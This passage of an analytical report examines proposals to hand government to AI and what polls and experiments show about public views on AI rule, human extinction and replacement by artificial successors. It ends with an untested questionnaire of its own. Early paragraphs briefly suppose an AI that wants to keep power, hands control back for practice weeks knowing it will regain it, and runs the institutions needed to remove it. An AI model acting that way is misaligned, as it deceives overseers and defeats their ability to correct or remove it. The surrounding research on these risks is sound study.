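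Competition makes this worse, as it does in gradual disempowerment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says that handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that in practice organisations converge on bringing the machine future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goals. A country that kept thousands of people in reserve to run its ministries would have an expense its rivals had cut. Voters would also need to know when to reverse the handover, and the AI might be their main source of information about how well it was governing.

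Regular practice would slow the decay. If people ran each delegated service themselves for one week a year, they would give up about 2% of the benefit and find out whether they still could. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has called for AI companies to report to the government how much of their development work they have automated, which would help at the companies themselves. Practice has limits, though, because an AI that wanted to keep power could still hand it over for a week each year, knowing that it would get it back.

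For a single service, such as air traffic control or drug doses, a handover could probably stay revocable if people paid to keep humans trained to do the work. A handover of government as a whole seems much less likely to stay revocable, because the AI would be running the institutions that people would need to use to remove it. Some of Alexander's five versions might be easier to revoke than others. Parekh lists "President Claude" and "Night Watchman" among them. A president normally serves a fixed term, and in political theory a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The version called "God" permits the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, which includes refusing to give back control, so adding "until we ask you to stop" would make it a different proposal.

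Some supporters of handover wouldn't want to add those words. If the aim is better administration, keeping the right to take power back has little downside and protects against mistakes. But if the aim is to keep dangerous people from controlling superintelligence, then whoever can recall the AI is a danger too. A dictator who captured the recall system would control everything the AI had been running. People who favour handover for safety therefore have a reason to make it permanent, but then nobody could take power back if they were wrong about the AI.

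A democratic vote wouldn't fully solve this. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom doesn't entitle people to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. The case against a permanent handover is stronger, because the handover would also bind people who never agreed to it. If a majority voted for permanent AI rule in 2040, voters in 2080 would have no way to reverse the decision.

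## What people say when they are asked directly

Nobody has held a vote on permanent AI rule, but pollsters have begun to ask about it. In a poll published in November 2026, Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives the main results:

| Answer | Share |
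|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Teslo points out that a slightly larger share, 23%, favoured an American takeover of Greenland in a Pew Research Center survey.

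### Who answered, and what they pictured

Blue Rose selected its sample to represent American adults. With 2,000 people picked at random, chance would rarely move a figure by more than about two percentage points, but pollsters seldom have a random sample. Blue Rose Research (2026) used online panels for its earlier polls on AI. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), which published some of the firm's data, explains that Blue Rose corrected the results to represent registered voters. This correction works for traits the pollster can measure, such as age, but it doesn't help if people who join survey panels are unusually comfortable with technology or unusually worried about it. Still, even a five-point error would leave every majority in the table above 50%.

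What people pictured when they answered matters more. Teslo describes the results as a rejection of "AI gone right", because Blue Rose asked about hopeful futures instead of catastrophes. That reading is correct only if respondents pictured something hopeful. A person who hears "a world run by superintelligent AI" may think of a film in which machines hunt people down, and would reject that world for the same reason an AI company would. Blue Rose could check by telling a random half of the sample that everyone in this world is healthy, rich and safe. If 59% of that half still said no, Teslo's reading would be right.

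*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, criticises an earlier Blue Rose report for leading with the finding that 69% of Americans thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". It calls this a science-fiction hypothetical and complains that the report buried a much more even split, with 44% optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. It also objects that Blue Rose showed people a political advertisement claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then measured how far this moved them towards the Democrats.

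The objection to hypotheticals goes too far, because people need to be asked about succession before it happens, and until then every question about it is hypothetical. But ITIF's figures do show that people's answers depend heavily on which question they are asked. Many of the same people must be optimistic about the AI they expect and pessimistic about AI that surpasses them.

### Rule by AI and replacement by AI

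Most of these answers are about who should be in charge. The respondents disagree with supporters of handover, but their answers show very little about their views on replacement. Someone can insist that humans make all major decisions for as long as humans exist, yet not care much whether any exist in a thousand years. Replacement is possible without handover, since Shiller's last generation could run its own affairs to the end.

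The 45% who want no superintelligent agents come closest to an answer. They seem to prefer a future with only humans to one that humans share with successors, at least if the successors are superintelligent. But Blue Rose's figure doesn't show whether they would prefer successors alone to nothing at all. Some might agree with Lavazza and Vilaça that if humanity is doomed anyway, it would be better to leave something behind.

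If 59% of the sample reject a world run by superintelligent AI and 45% want no such AI to exist, at least 14% must reject its rule without opposing its existence. These people may hold the coexistence view, or they may want very clever tools.

Pressing the button in the Blue Rose poll would stop AI from advancing, which would prevent replacement but also mean giving up whatever medicines and wealth AI would have brought. In the poll, 58% said they would press it anyway, which suggests strong opposition. People who wouldn't press it aren't necessarily successionists, since a cancer patient, for example, has an obvious reason to want new medicines.

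Other recent polls also show that Americans are wary. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Using AI more doesn't seem to have made people want to be governed by it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but respondents were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them.

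However, when the Heartland Institute (2025) and the pollster Rasmussen Reports asked 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 about a theoretical proposal to let advanced AI control most public policy decisions, 41% supported it. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) adds that 35% would let an AI system control the world's largest militaries "with the goal of reducing war casualties", while 56% were opposed. The military question states a benefit and no drawback, which probably increased support. Older people might have answered differently. Even so, if anything like 41% of young voters mean what they said, Torres is wrong that practically nobody wants AI to take over. But few of them can have thought about it for long, and voters fed up with Congress may support almost any alternative.

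### Questions that come close to succession

Surveys that mention sentient or conscious AI are more relevant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which draws on a US survey from 2021 and 2023, found that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, although 63% wanted a ban on AI smarter than humans. This is evidence that people can care about a machine's welfare without wanting it to surpass them. In the Blue Rose poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, so support can't have been above 28%. Opinion may have hardened in the three years between the surveys, but the word "sentient" probably explains some of the gap, since people may be more willing to grant rights to something that can suffer.

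*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) directly tested the effect of a change in wording. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, and to say whether they would support the project. Some respondents read only this scenario, while others also read either that the company had safeguards or that it had none.

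| What the public read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 30% |
| No safeguards | 21% | 60% |

Many people, then, will accept the creation of a conscious machine if someone seems to be handling it carefully. This doesn't show that they would accept being replaced by one, because the question didn't specify whether the machine would be a colleague, a pet or an heir.

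In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans to rate reasons for not developing it. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* lists "replacement" and "extinction" among the top reasons. The full report (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers don't put proper safeguards in place.

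A rating like this combines two opinions. Someone might rate replacement low because they think it would be fine or because they think it will never happen. A high rating is easier to interpret, since a person who welcomed replacement probably wouldn't call it a reason to stop. The Sentience Institute has studied what people expect from a world with widespread sentient AI, but those expectations are only forecasts.

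No one in these surveys was asked whether it would be acceptable for artificial successors to exist *instead of* humans, but researchers have asked in some detail how bad it would be if humans were gone.

### How bad people think extinction would be

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports an experiment based on Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and human extinction. Parfit had expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the war than between the war and extinction. The experiment replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable.

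Schubert and colleagues first asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked only those participants which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. People who chose the second step count as finding extinction "uniquely bad", because they think losing the last fifth of humanity is worse than losing the first four-fifths.

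The team randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain to one of five versions of the experiment. One was the plain version. In another, the victims were zebras, and in a third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fifth, utopian version, survivors' descendants would have a future without war, crime or sadness, "better than today in every conceivable way". The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

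| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | Britain | US | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people answered the plain version as Parfit expected. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the deaths, which would explain why more of them find extinction uniquely bad when the victims are zebras, or when humans become sterile and nobody is killed. Among Americans, though, the difference between the sterility and plain versions could have been due to chance. People also seem to overlook the future unless someone mentions it. A reminder alone doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, and telling them the future would be a utopia raised it by another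 26 percentage points.

This is awkward for anyone who opposes artificial successors. The description of a splendid future persuaded people that extinction would be a special loss, but Shiller and Faggella also appeal to splendid futures when they argue for artificial successors. If people object to extinction because all that happiness would be lost, they might object less if the successors would have it instead.

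The experiment doesn't test whether people would find extinction less bad if artificial successors survived. In the utopian version, participants read that extinction meant the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", which rules out successors who inherit it. A sixth version could remove that loss by having everyone die but artificial beings who remember human history go on to live in the same utopia. If people value a good future whoever has it, the share who find extinction uniquely bad should fall well below 77%. If they want the future to be human, the share should stay about the same. Adding successors to the sterility version would be a better test, because it is close to Shiller's proposal and horror at eight billion deaths wouldn't affect the answers. However, Shiller would let people choose, while in the experiment the sterility simply happens to them.

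The screening question also removed some of the people most relevant here. Of the 257 British participants who read the plain version, 44 gave a different ranking and never reached the second question, as did 34 of the 99 Oxford students. Some had probably misread the task, but the group would also have included anyone who thought total extinction better than a ruined world.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

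| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 143 Chinese, 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

About a third of each sample did not call extinction bad. This doesn't make them potential successionists, since a person could call extinction good for the sake of wild animals, or answer "neither" because nobody would be left to mind. Coleman and colleagues told the 2024 sample that extinction meant no human being would ever live again, but not whether anything would take our place.

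People's reasons for thinking extinction bad would not all apply equally to replacement. One of the most popular was that all human progress would be lost, but successors might preserve it. Another was the pain of the people dying, which a gradual and voluntary extinction could avoid. Most participants had assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, though they tended to think extinction bad even without it. A third popular reason, the duty to protect future generations, could count against replacement or, as in Shiller's argument, in favor of it, depending on who counts as a future generation.

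Coleman and colleagues also found that people gave extinction risk a lower priority when they had to compare it with other issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Succession polls could have the same problem, since many people will say humanity should survive even if they would give up very little for it.

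### A question with two outcomes in it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey of AI researchers. It drew responses in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, these figures don't show how likely respondents thought each was on its own.

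News reports often shorten this to a 5% chance of extinction. But a researcher who thought extinction had a 5% chance and disempowerment none would answer 5%, and so would one who thought extinction had a 0.1% chance and disempowerment 4.9%. An answer of 5% shows only that the researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5% or less. We can't tell from this question whether humans survive in the outcomes researchers have in mind, which is among the first things anyone would want to know about a forecast of succession.

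The wording also makes the answer depend on respondents' values, although it is supposed to be a forecast. Suppose two researchers both see a 60% chance that kindly machines will govern contented humans forever. One thinks this would be nearly as bad as extinction and includes the 60% in the answer. The other would welcome it, so doesn't count it as "severe" disempowerment and leaves it out. They could answer 61% and 1% even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

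Another of the survey's questions has the opposite fault. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave human extinction as an example of "extremely bad". Most people would agree with that label, but a researcher who expected extinction and didn't mind it would have no suitable category for that probability.

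Different wordings produced different numbers. When the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI, the median rose to 10%. That is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different researchers answered the two versions, but with 1,321 and 661 respondents, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Mentioning loss of control probably made respondents imagine a specific story. The survey's forecasts of automation were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

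These numbers come from a survey taken when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and researchers' opinions may have changed a great deal since. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025, that the group had run another round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

Other surveys have also adopted the merged question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an adapted version that organisers put to the audience of a talk at Harvard. The mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure from 2023. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion. We also can't tell from it how many in the audience expected to die and how many expected to live under machines.

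Repeating an old question lets researchers compare answers over time. The simplest solution is to keep the merged question and add a second asking how much of the probability respondents assign to extinction.

### Coding what speakers have already said

Researchers can also analyse what people have already said in public. The study *Why They Disagree*, whose December 2025 version collected seven arguments for AI as a successor species, uses long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them with scientists and technology executives. A revised version from September 2026 covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

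Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI and break each summary into conclusions and premises. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value judgement. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and decided on a final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

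The labels are close to what a reader needs to separate forecasts of succession from approval of it. About 95% of forecasts were explicit, but 42.5% of value judgements were not, so the models had to infer them. Guests who predict that machines will take over will usually say so outright, but listeners often have to guess whether they think this is good.

The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk. Of the underlying conflicts between their arguments, 40% were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people can prevent it. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion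 machine.

This suggests that most public argument about existential risk isn't between people who want humanity to survive and people who don't. But the optimist label could hide some exceptions, because a guest who expects humans to die out and have glorious successors might also sound like an optimist. The seven successor arguments came from six speakers on one podcast. They show that the idea has articulate supporters or forecasters among Fridman's guests, but they don't show how common it is elsewhere.

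As it stands, the method would tend to remove evidence of strategic ambiguity. The models work from summaries, and a summary of an ambiguous sentence usually settles on one meaning. They also fill gaps in an argument as if the speaker meant to be coherent. Given Musk's "great success condition", one model might add the premise that machines should inherit the universe, and the other that a doomed species should make the best of things. GPT-4.1 would then pick one premise or blend them, and the result would no longer show the disagreement that indicated ambiguity.

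The study also excludes pairs of opposing conclusions from the same speaker, because it is about disagreement between people. There were 40 such pairs on existential risk. A person using a motte-and-bailey would probably appear in these pairs, along with people who had changed their minds or were discussing different scenarios.

Both problems look fixable. Researchers could run the models on the original words twenty times and count each reading. A sentence read as approval eleven times and as only a forecast nine times would deserve a closer look. They could also list each speaker's conflicting conclusions by date and note who was listening. These checks would identify ambiguous speech but not the reason for it, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Working out whether someone was vague on purpose would take evidence that a transcript rarely contains.

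### A specimen questionnaire

It would be simpler to ask. The following questionnaire is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| What it measures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1. How likely is it that AI will do at least 99% of the world's research, planning and writing in 2100? | 0–100% |
| Forecast | 2. How likely is it that humans will be alive in 2100 but unable to overrule AI? | 0–100% |
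| Forecast | 3. How likely is it that in 2100 there will be no humans, and AI will carry on without them? | 0–100% |
| Acceptance | 4. Suppose AI governs permanently and people live in comfort, but can never take power back. Is this acceptable? | Yes, no, not sure |
| Acceptance | 5. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no more children. The last humans die of old age, and AIs that enjoy their lives carry on. Is this acceptable? | Yes, no, not sure |
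| Preference | 6. Rank these futures from best to worst: humans and such AIs together, humans only, such AIs only, neither. | Any order, ties allowed |
| Duty | 7. What should people today do about the outcome in question 5? | They must bring it about; it would be good to, but they needn't; either is fine; it would be good to prevent it, but they needn't; they must prevent it |

Question 5 leaves out killing and coercion so that a "no" is an objection to replacement itself. The pollster could tell a random half of the sample that the AIs feel nothing, to measure how much consciousness matters to respondents. Question 6 is the four-outcome comparison, which identifies people who accept replacement but don't prefer it. Question 7 has five answers because some people, such as Shiller, think replacement would be good but that people may be entitled to refuse it.

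Each person has to answer all seven questions, because the combination of answers distinguishes the claims. Someone who answers 90% to question 3, "no" to question 5 and "must prevent" to question 7 expects replacement and fears it. Someone who answers 1%, "yes" and "it would be good to" thinks replacement is desirable but doesn't expect to see it. A headline about people who "believe AI will replace humanity" would cover the first person but not the second.

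Asking staff at AI companies questions 2 and 4 confidentially would also give a better estimate than Teslo's of how many insiders favour handover, because the answers would distinguish people who want AI to govern from people who are resigned to it.

Careless answers would be a serious problem if few people accept the strong claim. In 2022, Coleman and colleagues excluded 13 of 198 American recruits and 59 of 202 Chinese recruits for failing an attention check. Suppose 2% of people sincerely accept replacement, and 6% of those who pass the checks pick answers at random. A third of the random answers to question 5 will be "yes", which adds another 2%, so about half of the apparent successionists will have answered at random.

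Later questions would identify most people who answer at random. Such a person has a one in three chance of saying "yes" to question 5, about a one in two chance of ranking AIs alone above humans alone in question 6, and a two in five chance of choosing one of the first two answers to question 7. Only one in 15 would do all three, or 0.4% of the sample. Keeping only people who give all three answers would also remove sincere people who find replacement acceptable but no better than human survival, so a pollster should use this filter only to count people who want humans replaced.
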